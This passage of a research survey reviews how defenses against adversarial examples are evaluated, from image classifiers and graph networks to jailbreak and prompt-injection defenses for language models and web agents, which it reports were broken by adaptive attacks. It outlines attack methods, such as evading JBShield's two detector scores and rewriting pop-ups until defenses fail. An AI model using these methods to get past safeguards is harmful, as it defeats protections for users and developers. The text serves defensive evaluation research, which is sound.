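But those eight points account for little more than a quarter of the gain from the contest network to the 73.71% of 2024. The other 21.5 points are improvements over a well-tuned baseline, measured with an attack suite that is reliable for this kind of network. The study of early stopping showed that new loss functions contributed little of the progress, not that robustness had stood still. Later experiments support that finding about loss functions. Most of the progress came from more and better images, with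 larger networks and longer training to make use of them.

### Simple and complex methods in 2025

The 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* counts at this budget all date from 2018 to 2024. Work from 2025 and 2026 has done more to explain or refine existing methods than to set new records. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) examined the components of two methods designed to increase the margin, which is the distance from an image to the nearest point where the network's prediction changes.

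The simple method estimates the margin from the logits and their gradients:

R = ( z_y − z_k ) / ‖ ∇z_y − ∇z_k ‖₁,

where y is the correct class and k the strongest rival. For a linear classifier this is exact. For the two-input classifier with weights (2, −1), it gives 1.5/3 = 0.5, the budget at which the answer flipped. The complex method, DyART, searches for the boundary with FAB, uses a smoothed version of that boundary to save computation, penalizes small margins exponentially, and calculates more accurately how the margin depends on the weights.

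Brooks and colleagues added parts of DyART to the simple method on a VGG-16, an older and relatively small network. They left out DyART's weight averaging and its 10 million generated images to keep the comparison clear. They tuned the main settings and used adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training early. The table gives the most robust version of each method under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy (APGD), one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

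| Method | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With ordinary training first | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With ordinary training first and exponential penalty | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB to measure the margin | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB and smoothed boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

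Brooks and colleagues conclude that a first phase of ordinary training and the exponential penalty are very beneficial, but their AutoAttack results don't support this. The version with 49.26% accuracy under one attack has almost no robustness under the full AutoAttack suite, so the two additions mainly made a weak attack fail. The 0.13% is at most a tiny improvement.

A likely cause is that the simple method treats the denominator of R as fixed when computing updates, to save computation, so training can seem to increase the margin just by making all the logits larger. Very large logits make the cross-entropy attack fail but not AutoAttack's targeted attack, as with the softmax network in Croce and Hein's tests. With the exponential penalty, raising the margin term's weight from 25 to 1,000 increased accuracy under the cross-entropy attack from 26.78% to 49.26%, but accuracy under AutoAttack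 stayed practically zero, which is consistent with this explanation. Brooks and colleagues did not test the explanation, which they could do by dividing the logits by a constant before the attack.

DyART is the only method in the comparison with substantial robustness under AutoAttack. The team attributes this to DyART's more accurate gradients, which is plausible, but they never added those gradients alone to the simple method, and DyART also differs in its other components and settings. They also didn't train the VGG-16 with plain PGD, so the experiment can't show whether 33.24% is good for this network or whether that older, simpler method would have done better.

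The same question applies to newer components added to existing networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents one, called A3, and reports a gain of 4.99 points over adversarial training alone on a ResNet-18 under a combination of attacks. Changing the weight decay can produce a difference of that size. In the paper's results for a wide network, FTA2C, a competing component from the same year, had a robust accuracy of 48.10% under the strongest attack. In 2020, Pang and colleagues measured 52.19% under AutoAttack for a network of the same design with plain PGD training and no added component. Adding FTA2C to that better baseline might still improve it, but only an experiment could show this.

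## The evaluation rules that followed

A few recurring mistakes caused most of the failures in the earlier sections, and researchers have written rules to prevent them. The rules for attacks come mainly from the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues. Each item on their checklist would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations. The rules for baselines came later, from the experiments on early stopping and tuning.

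### Rules for the attack

Every defense needs a precise threat model, because without one its inventors can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope. The threat model can define the attacker's goal more narrowly than causing any error. For example, the defender of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. The threat model can also limit what the attacker knows and how much the input can change, but it must not restrict which method the attacker uses.

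Evaluators must assume a white-box attacker. Any secret the defender keeps must be replaceable and impossible to work out by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each input meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Assuming a white-box attacker also rules out tests against attackers who don't know the defense exists. Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker in 2017, but only to show that some detectors failed even against it. They later regretted not making this clear and asked other researchers not to cite their study to justify such tests.

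Researchers should release their code and trained weights, because a short paper rarely describes every detail of a defense. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as attacking them. The weights should also be the ones that produced the published figures, unlike those Kannan and colleagues released for logit pairing.

An attack should run until more steps stop helping. A simple check is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate rises. With perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 small steps, though the attack on one defense needed a million. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low limit raises the reported robustness without making the model much safer in practice. The ten-step evaluation of Ensemble Diversity would have failed the doubling check.

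Carlini and colleagues warn that the items on their checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A defense could satisfy every item and still be useless, and PGD adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses they knew of, did not satisfy them all.

### Tests that expose a broken attack

Some results are impossible if the attack works properly, so they reveal a fault even to a reader who knows nothing about the defense.

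- With an unlimited budget, accuracy must fall to zero, because the attacker can replace the image with one from another class. At half the range of pixel values, where every image can become the same grey, accuracy can be no better than random guessing.
- Many steps must do at least as well as one, because an attacker with many steps could take one and stop.
- White-box attacks must do at least as well as black-box ones, because an attacker who knows the weights could ignore them and run the black-box attack.

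A real algorithm can break these rules, since PGD does not run a black-box method as part of its search. When that happens, the algorithm has missed adversarial examples that the attacker could have found.

The following table contains invented results for a defense on a dataset with ten equally common classes.

| Attack | Budget | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88% |
| One gradient step | 8/255 | 71% |
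| PGD, 50 steps | 8/255 | 62% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 62% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 16/255 | 55% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 128/255 | 41% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 255/255 | 38% |
| Black-box random search | 8/255 | 47% |

The defense fails two tests. First, accuracy under PGD is still 38% when the attacker may change every pixel to any value, and it is 41% at 128/255, where true accuracy cannot exceed 10%. Second, the black-box search lowers accuracy 15 points further than PGD at 8/255. Both failures suggest that the gradients are misleading and that PGD has converged to a poor solution. A paper could omit these results and still look careful, because the remaining rows show PGD beating the single-step attack, gaining nothing from extra steps and doing better with larger budgets.

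The 62% figure is therefore too high, and the true robust accuracy is at most 47%. It may be lower, because the two attacks can succeed on different images. If PGD succeeds on 7 of every 47 images that withstand the random search, only 40% of all images withstand both attacks. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if every attack fails on it, instead of reporting a separate average for each attack.

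Other checks help locate the fault. If a defense uses randomness, an evaluator can fix the random choice and attack again. If the attack still fails, randomness was not the obstacle, and the attack probably has a bug. An evaluator can also remove the protective components and attack the remaining model, which should be easy to fool.

### Indicators of attack failure

These checks depend on someone remembering to run them. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) automated part of the work in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, with six warnings that a program can compute while a gradient attack runs.

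| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | Average over random changes, as in EOT |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later, harmless image | Return the best image found |
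| Incomplete optimization | The loss is still improving at the end | Use more steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified copy but not the defense | Attack the complete defense |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

The fourth indicator measures how much of the attack's total progress came in its last ten steps. For an attack that tries to lower a loss, let L̂ₙ be the lowest loss it has found after n steps. The indicator computes

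D = ( L̂ₙ₋₁₀ − L̂ₙ ) / ( max L̂ − min L̂ )

and gives a warning if D is at least 1%. If the lowest loss falls from 5 to 1 over the whole run, and from 1.2 to 1 in the last ten steps, then D is 0.2/4, or 5%, so the attack needs more steps.

Silent success was a newly discovered and surprisingly common fault. The PGD code in the four most popular attack libraries returned the last image of the run even if an earlier one had fooled the network.

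Pintor and colleagues reran the evaluations of seven defenses and used the warnings to repair the attacks. They tested only 100 images per defense, so small differences mean little, but the drops in robust accuracy are large.

| Defense | Main warnings | Original attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Unstable predictions | 67% | 9% |
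| Input transformations | Unstable predictions, incomplete optimization | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Incomplete optimization | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength, one detector | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Incomplete optimization, unconstrained failure | 75% | 3% |

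For comparison, they ran PGD on an adversarially trained network, and no indicator gave a warning. Its robust accuracy was 48%.

For k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators still gave warnings after the repairs. The remaining 9% was probably too high, because Tramèr and colleagues had reduced a network with the same defense to almost zero. The program correctly reported that the attack could improve, but it could not design a better one. The last two repairs in the list of indicators, attacking the complete defense and changing the loss, still require a person.

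It is also possible to conclude too much from a warning. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six more robust networks, five of them from RobustBench. The unconstrained attack failed on some images for every network, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. For the RobustBench networks, the warning may mean only that Auto-PGD gets stuck at budgets far above 8/255, since AutoAttack's scores for networks of this kind have held up well. The sixth network is more suspicious because the unconstrained attack failed on all ten images tried and the measured robust accuracy was 90%, far above anything on the leaderboard.

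### Planting an adversarial example

An attack that triggers no warning may still be too weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test for this by modifying the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checking whether the attack finds it.

For example, the two-input classifier that rounds its inputs to the nearest tenth is robust at x = (1, 0.5) with a budget of 0.3, since it fails only at budgets above 0.55. Plain PGD finds no adversarial example there, but it would find none at any budget because rounding makes the gradient zero. A test of PGD keeps the rounding but replaces the scoring rule with one that outputs "planted" if the rounded second input is larger than the rounded first, and "clean" otherwise. The new rule labels x and all points within 0.1 of it "clean", but it labels (0.7,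 0.8), which is at the edge of the budget, "planted". Plain PGD still doesn't move from x, so it fails the test. PGD with BPDA passes because it lowers the first input and raises the second until it reaches the planted point. Plain PGD was right about the original classifier only by luck, since it would also find no adversarial example at a budget of 0.6, where one exists.

For a neural network and a given test image, the procedure is as follows:

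1. Make random altered copies of the image, some well inside the budget and some at its edge.
2. Run them through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the edge copies from the inner ones, counting the original image as an inner copy.
4. Skip the image if the new layer makes any mistake. Otherwise, each edge copy is an adversarial example for the original image.
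5. Run the defense's original attack on the new classifier and record whether it succeeds. Run a random search with about the same number of tries for comparison.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. For a defense with a detector, they plant only copies that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this test if the detector rarely rejects anything, so they also run an inverted test, in which the attack must find an image that the detector rejects.

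They applied the test to thirteen published defenses whose original robustness figures were too high, and eleven of the original attacks failed it. Nobody had yet broken two of those eleven defenses. For one, by Sarkar and colleagues, the original attack scored 0.04, meaning it missed a planted example 96% of the time. The code let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack, which altered the network under test. Fixing this and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect score and lowered robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defense used a detector, which the original attack ignored. That attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests, which led to a new attack that scored 0.99 and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

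Two faulty evaluations passed the test. EMPIR's attack tried to move each image away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test cannot detect this error because the modified network always classifies the image correctly before the attack. For feature scattering, the modified network was so easy to fool that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time.

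Whether an attack passes also depends on how hard the evaluator makes the test. Zimmermann and colleagues compared three attacks on one defense, which left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. When they moved the new decision boundary closer to the planted examples, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while the strongest still succeeded every time. They recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack passes. This gives a defender a lot of freedom in setting the difficulty, so the score means little unless the attack also does much better than random search.

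Four of the improved attacks that broke these defenses still failed the test. Tramèr and colleagues had expected one of them, the attack on Mixup Inference, to work better with more steps. The defenses these four attacks broke may therefore be weaker than the latest figures suggest.

### Rules for the baseline

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers who compare a new defense with an earlier one to use the earlier defense's corrected accuracy. If the claimed accuracy was 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the comparison should use 80%. They also ask researchers to report clean accuracy and, for detectors, a curve showing how many ordinary images the detector rejects at each threshold.

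The remaining rules follow from the experiments on early stopping and tuning. The new method and plain adversarial training should use the same architecture, data and training budget, and receive equally careful tuning, because a difference in weight decay or training images alone can change the result by several points. Both networks should also be tested with the same attack, since even two versions of PGD can give results almost a point apart.

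Researchers should choose the checkpoint using held-out images under attack, not the test set, which cost Rice and colleagues only 0.2 points.

A paper should report both the best checkpoint and the last one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plain training has a robust accuracy of 50% at its best checkpoint and 42% at its last, while a new method has 49% at both. The new method prevents robust overfitting, and a paper that reported only the last checkpoints could claim a gain of seven points. But stopping plain training early gives a slightly more robust network than the new method does.

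### Both sets of rules applied to graph networks

In 2022, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues applied strong attacks and a fair baseline together in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using information about each node and its neighbours. The attacker adds or removes a limited number of links, either before training (poisoning) or after it (evasion).

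"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" surveyed 49 defenses and found that almost none of their inventors had used an adaptive attack. The usual test was to attack an ordinary graph network and pass the altered graph to the defended one. The paper instead designed attacks for each of seven popular defenses of different types, chosen before any experiments were run. One of these, Jaccard-GCN, removes links between nodes with dissimilar features, because earlier attacks tended to add such links. An attacker who knows this adds links that the filter will keep.

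They also tuned every defense to be as robust as possible without losing clean accuracy, and tuned an undefended graph convolutional network (GCN) the same way. For each network, they plotted accuracy against the number of altered links and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a model that ignores links. On this scale, 0 is no better than discarding the graph and 1 is perfect accuracy. The table gives the scores on Cora ML, a standard dataset, when the attacker alters the graph after training.

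| Network | Attack designed for the undefended GCN | Attack designed for this network |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| RGCN | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| ProGNN | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| GNNGuard | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| GRAND | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| SVD-GCN | 0.28 | 0.02 |

In the first column, all seven defenses beat the undefended network. In the second, three are worse, one is equal, two are barely better, and only Soft-Median-GDC is clearly better. Better attacks alone would have shown that the defenses were weaker than they seemed, but a reader could still have thought a score of 0.18 or 0.21 meant useful protection. The baseline shows that users would have had the same robustness without a defense.

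Across all settings, adaptive attacks lowered the scores by 40% on average. Almost half of the defenses did worse than the undefended network, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some of their advantage, though it depended on the dataset. The main experiments cover only two small datasets, and Mujkanovic and colleagues did not test adversarial training for graphs.

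They released their altered graphs as a quick first test for new defenses. A defense that fails on any of the graphs is not robust, but passing on all of them is only weak evidence of robustness. For example, SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had left out the graphs designed to attack it, even though the attack designed for it almost completely defeated it.

### The same fault in privacy research

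In a model inversion attack on a face-recognition network, the attacker tries to reconstruct a recognizable picture of a person in the training data. The attacker searches through images from a face generator, using the network's gradients to find one that the network confidently identifies as that person. A defense that disrupts those gradients can therefore seem to protect privacy without removing the private information from the network.

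Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that researchers often tested recent defenses with a fixed attack at its published settings. In their own tests, Smith et al. kept the generator and the networks but changed the loss and raised the attack's learning rate tenfold. For each network, they report the most successful of the original attack and two new versions. They use a separate classifier to judge whether a reconstruction shows the right person.

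On the FaceScrub dataset, the new attacks raised the success rate from 10.5% to 69.2% against the NegLS defense, from 40.1% to 87.3% against Trap-MID, and from 82.3% to 96.9% against an undefended network. Trap-MID's apparent advantage over no defense shrank from 42 percentage points to under 10, while NegLS kept an advantage of 28 points. On the CelebA dataset, a network defended with MID leaked more than the undefended one, with an attack success rate of 78.1% compared with 69.5%. With the main architecture, the new attacks outperformed the old one on 25 of the 26 combinations of model and dataset.

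These are general changes to the attack, and an attack designed for a particular defense might extract more. The measured result also depends on the classifier that judges the reconstructions. For one adversarially trained network, the standard classifier recognized 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained classifier recognized 90.1% of them. Smith and colleagues treat neither figure as the true one, but the gap means a single classifier is not enough to support a claim of privacy.

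### How widely researchers follow the rules

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that adaptive testing of new defenses for image classifiers was rare in 2017 but nearly universal by 2020.

Yet better attacks broke all thirteen defenses in their study, and Pintor and colleagues wrote that researchers had "mostly neglected" the 2019 guidelines. This is compatible with the estimate, which counts any paper that tried an adaptive attack, even a weak one.

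*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 250 publications, lists strong adaptive attacks, equal budgets and standard test suites as established best practice. This suggests that researchers accept the rules, but it doesn't show how many follow them. The graph and model-inversion studies suggest that neighbouring fields don't automatically adopt the rules, since each study found such a field repeating mistakes that image researchers had documented years before.

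There is less evidence on baselines. Pang and colleagues found that early stopping was rare in the papers they compared in 2020, and no later count shows whether this has changed. Brooks and colleagues' 2025 comparison of margin methods followed only some of the rules, using early stopping but leaving out plain PGD training.

### Objections to the rules

None of the tests described here can establish robustness, because nobody can prove that an attack was strong enough. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. An error in a proof does not show that the theorem is false, but it removes the reason to believe it. Similarly, a failed test is enough to reject an evaluation, even if nobody has broken the defense. Passing the tests gives weaker evidence, which grows as more people attack the defense and fail.

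The rules also leave most of the work to the inventors of defenses, who may have little experience with attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that inventors should do this work because they are making the claim. The time required varies. Mujkanovic and colleagues took half an hour to get a first working attack on Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN. Outsiders cannot do all of this work. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper that re-evaluated defenses for every ten that proposed them. But inventors want their defense to succeed, so outside checks remain useful even when inventors follow every rule. The rules still allow modest claims, such as the one for cascade adversarial training, which held up.

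Another complaint is that small changes to pixel values are a narrow threat. A network that resists them may still fail when someone rotates the image or adds ordinary noise, so the 2019 guidelines recommend testing for those changes too if a defense claims general robustness. The small-change test is still useful for finding weak networks, and the threat is now less theoretical. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) concede in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples had long been mostly a curiosity, but they show that subtle changes made with plain PGD on public models now mislead commercial systems that answer questions about images.

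Certified defenses come with a proof that no allowed change alters the answer, so they seem to avoid the problem. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but usually someone has to design the network around the proof method. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, certified defenses were also still less robust than adversarial training as of 2022. The five-layer network on RobustBench with a proven lower bound is barely more accurate on unaltered images than the 2017 contest network is under AutoAttack. A proof also covers only the particular images someone has checked, not the next image a user submits.

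## The same checks applied to language-model defenses

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its developer wants it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in an email, web page or other material so that a model reading it for a user does what the outsider wants instead. Injections are most dangerous when the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools to send messages, move files or make payments.

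Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal. A low rate, like a high robust accuracy, may mean only that the attack was weak.

### Why text is harder to test

Researchers testing image defenses could at least agree on a perturbation budget and count the errors. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models have no test this clear. Attackers can usually write whatever they like, so there is no common budget for comparing two defenses. People also disagree about which answers are harmful, and some successful attacks are trivial, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text that the user typed in.

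Researchers often use another language model to judge large numbers of answers, which introduces errors. Many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack that works on the defended model may also cause the judge to make mistakes. A defense that filters its answers with the same judge would get a perfect score by definition. A model that refuses every request would too, so an evaluation also has to measure how useful the model remains.

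Searching for attacks is also harder. PGD relies on small steps, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a small step away from one token doesn't lead to another. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that one well-known gradient method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize a string of only 20 tokens. PGD often needs no more than a few hundred steps for an image. Skilled people regularly do better than automated attacks on language models, though no person could compete with PGD on images.

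### Twelve defenses under stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Carlini and Tramèr, who had worked on the 2020 study of thirteen image defenses, took part. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which usually used a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack not adapted to the defense.

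The team used four kinds of attack: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search in which a language model proposes changes, and human attackers. For each defense, they chose the kind they expected to work best. The table shows the highest success rate they report for the automated attacks.

| Defense | How it is meant to work | Success of the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
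| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimization | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to disrupt harmful internal states | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate models that flag suspicious text | Over 90% each |
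| PIGuard | Separate model that flags suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disturbs a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent on another task and compares its actions | 95% |

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and household tasks for agents, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defense and 95% of the time with it.

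More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On a selection of these challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants 100%. The participants' figure counts a success by any one of them, so it doesn't show that a typical participant would outperform the automated search.

Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates are not necessarily comparable across defenses. They followed each defense's original evaluation where they could, so the tasks, models and definitions of success vary. PIGuard's 71% therefore doesn't prove it is the strongest of the twelve. The results also don't give a failure rate for the whole field, because the team chose the defenses for variety.

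Some defenses still gave a little protection. PIGuard stopped 29% of the automated attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unskilled attackers, though detectors also flag some harmless text. For the three prompting defenses, the team found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the defense and those that worked without it.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

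JBShield detects jailbreaks from a model's internal activations. It computes one score for how harmful a request seems and another for how closely it resembles a known type of jailbreak, and flags the request only if both scores are high. Its inventors reported a 0% attack success rate on the model Llama-3-8B, even for an attack adapted to the detector. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found no public code for that attack and built their own.

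A detector that requires two high scores fails if an attacker lowers either one. An attack that only weakened the model's tendency to refuse succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because the detector caught nearly every attempt. When the attack also lowered the harmfulness score, the success rate rose to 53.4%.

These rates leave out requests for which the search produced no candidate attack. The 53.4% is 47 successes among 88 candidates, from 100 harmful requests. An earlier version that attacked only the detector had 47 successes among 94 candidates, or 50%. Both versions succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests, and the final version has a higher rate only because it produced fewer candidates.

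The weakness doesn't depend on one setting of the detector. Derya and Sunar recalibrated it with between 10 and 50 examples of each kind of prompt, and the attack's success rate ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%. JBShield also has a second stage, which changes the model's activations to steer it towards a safe answer. This stage reduced the attack's success rate from 53.4% to 30.7%, so the full system retained some protection. However, the attack targeted only the detector, so one that also targeted the second stage might succeed more often.

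To replace the detector, Derya and Sunar designed Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. It measures how strongly the model's activations point in a direction associated with refusal, at three layers and for each of the last five tokens. These 15 numbers form a vector f. RTV then computes the Mahalanobis distance between f and the average μ for a group of ordinary prompts,

d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) ),

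where Σ describes how much the 15 numbers normally vary, separately and together. If the numbers varied independently, the formula would divide each deviation by its usual spread before combining them. A deviation of 0.3 would count as 3 for a number with a spread of 0.1, but as only 0.6 for one with a spread of 0.5. RTV computes the distance to a group of harmless prompts and to a group of openly harmful ones, and raises an alarm if both are large. An openly harmful prompt passes because the model can refuse it without help.

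With the threshold set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 attacks made against JBShield. At 1%, it caught 133. Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design and succeeded on 7% of requests, compared with 47% for JBShield.

The 7% may still be too low. The search was limited to 600 steps and used 514.5 on average, so most runs ended at or near the limit. Successful runs took only 181 steps on average, which suggests a higher limit would add few successes, but the paper doesn't report a test with twice as many steps. The attack was also designed only to make prompts resemble harmless ones, although RTV accepts prompts that resemble either group. All the experiments used a single model.

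RTV also detects some attacks less reliably than JBShield. On nine standard jailbreak attacks, JBShield detected between 77% and 100% of the prompts. RTV matched or beat it on six, but on the other three it detected 88%, 72% and 58%, compared with JBShield's 98%, 97% and 77%. But JBShield needs 30 examples of each type of jailbreak and assumes that the defender knows which type to expect, while RTV needs no jailbreak examples.

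### Agents that browse the web

Some injections reach an agent through what it sees on a screen. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses on copies of ten websites with ordinary-looking pop-ups whose buttons led somewhere harmful. An attack counted as a success if the agent typed text into a false sign-in page, granted a permission or requested a harmful download before the defense intervened. The tests covered browser-use agents, which receive a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, and computer-use agents, which receive only the screenshot. The researchers tested each type on 180 pages and ran every page three times.

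In the adaptive test, a language model received a description of the defense and rewrote the pop-up for up to ten rounds, using the defense's responses as feedback. The researchers then ran the chosen page three more times so that a lucky result during the search would not count.

| Defense | Browser-use: fixed, adaptive | Computer-use: fixed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3%, not reported | 92.0%, not reported |
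| WARD-2B: detects malicious pages | 87.0%, 92.0% | 91.5%, 96.1% |
| SnapGuard: inspects the screenshot | 15.9%, 80.6% | 24.3%, 78.3% |
| DeAction: checks each action against the task | 70.4%, 74.1% | 60.9%, 88.3% |
| In-context defense: shows the agent examples | 90.9%, 95.2% | 36.9%, 69.8% |
| Average of all defenses tested | 81.4%, 92.0% | 78.2%, 91.9% |

Although the adaptive averages of about 92% are striking, the fixed pages had already defeated most of the defenses. Adapting the attack made a large difference mainly for SnapGuard, and for DeAction and the in-context defense on the computer-use agent. SnapGuard had done well on the fixed pages largely because its check of image complexity reacted to plain borders in the screenshots. Similarly, one of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017 had relied on the black borders of digit images.

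The comparison also lacks a baseline for the adaptive attack on an undefended agent. One detector raised no alarms on the fixed pages, so the agent did exactly what it would have done without a defense, and the attack succeeded 89.3% of the time. The adaptive attack raised this to 95.6%. Since the detector had given the attacker nothing to evade, the rewritten pop-ups must have been more persuasive to the agent. Separating persuasion from evasion would require attacking the undefended agent with the same effort.

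Two defenses remained partly effective against the kinds of attack they suit. DeAction limited attack success to 43.3% on pages that asked the browser-use agent for a permission, and the in-context defense limited it to 46.7% on sign-in pages for the computer-use agent. But DeAction also raised a false alarm in 43 of the browser-use agent's 60 runs on harmless pages. Zhang and colleagues had replaced DeAction's guard model, so it might do better or worse with the original.

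They then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, which reduced the success rate to 0% for both agents. But the retrained detector also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent, up from 1.1% in both cases. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The figures before retraining match those for the fixed pages, so the 0% was apparently measured on fixed pages too and is little evidence of how the new detector would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

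### What could serve as a baseline

Language-model research has no baseline as well established as tuned adversarial training is for images. In 2023, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried several simple candidates in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, including filtering out improbable text, rewording the prompt, and adversarial training. The filter was well suited to catching the automated attacks of the time, which often produced gibberish. Derya and Sunar note that attackers can get past such filters by writing fluent text.

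Adversarial training is hard to carry over from image networks to language models. PGD training needs new attacks at every step, but a strong search against a language-model agent can take hundreds of complete runs per task, which is too slow for making thousands of training examples. Developers therefore often collect successful attacks in advance and train on those. Nasr and colleagues tested three defenses trained this way, and all three failed. They compare the approach to training image networks on weak or precomputed attacks, the mistake behind Tramèr and colleagues' theme T6.

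*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a larger collection gives better protection. The researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice cases, each pairing a user's task with an injected one. They retrained both models on each tool's successful injections in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the injected one. Supervised training taught it to act as it would have without the injection.

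The test used 40 cases from AgentDojo and three attacks that were absent from training. The table shows the number of cases in which the most successful attack hijacked the agent's task. The last column is for a third collection, described below.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
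| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PISmith found more successful injections than RL-Hammer on both models (7,132 versus 4,282 on Qwen3-4B, and 1,783 versus 1,671 on Llama-8B), but its collection gave weaker protection in three of the four set-ups. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), a news report on the study, adds that the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B. The test therefore measures performance on known weaknesses rather than typical tasks.

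This is weak evidence that larger collections do harm. Only one of the four differences is larger than two tasks, and four coin tosses give at least three heads 31% of the time. On Llama-8B, PISmith's collection was only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's. The results do support the weaker claim that finding more successful attacks doesn't guarantee better protection.

He and colleagues suspect that the attack tools kept reusing a few tricks in different words. Their own tool therefore gives an extra reward for variety,

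r = s · (1 − E),

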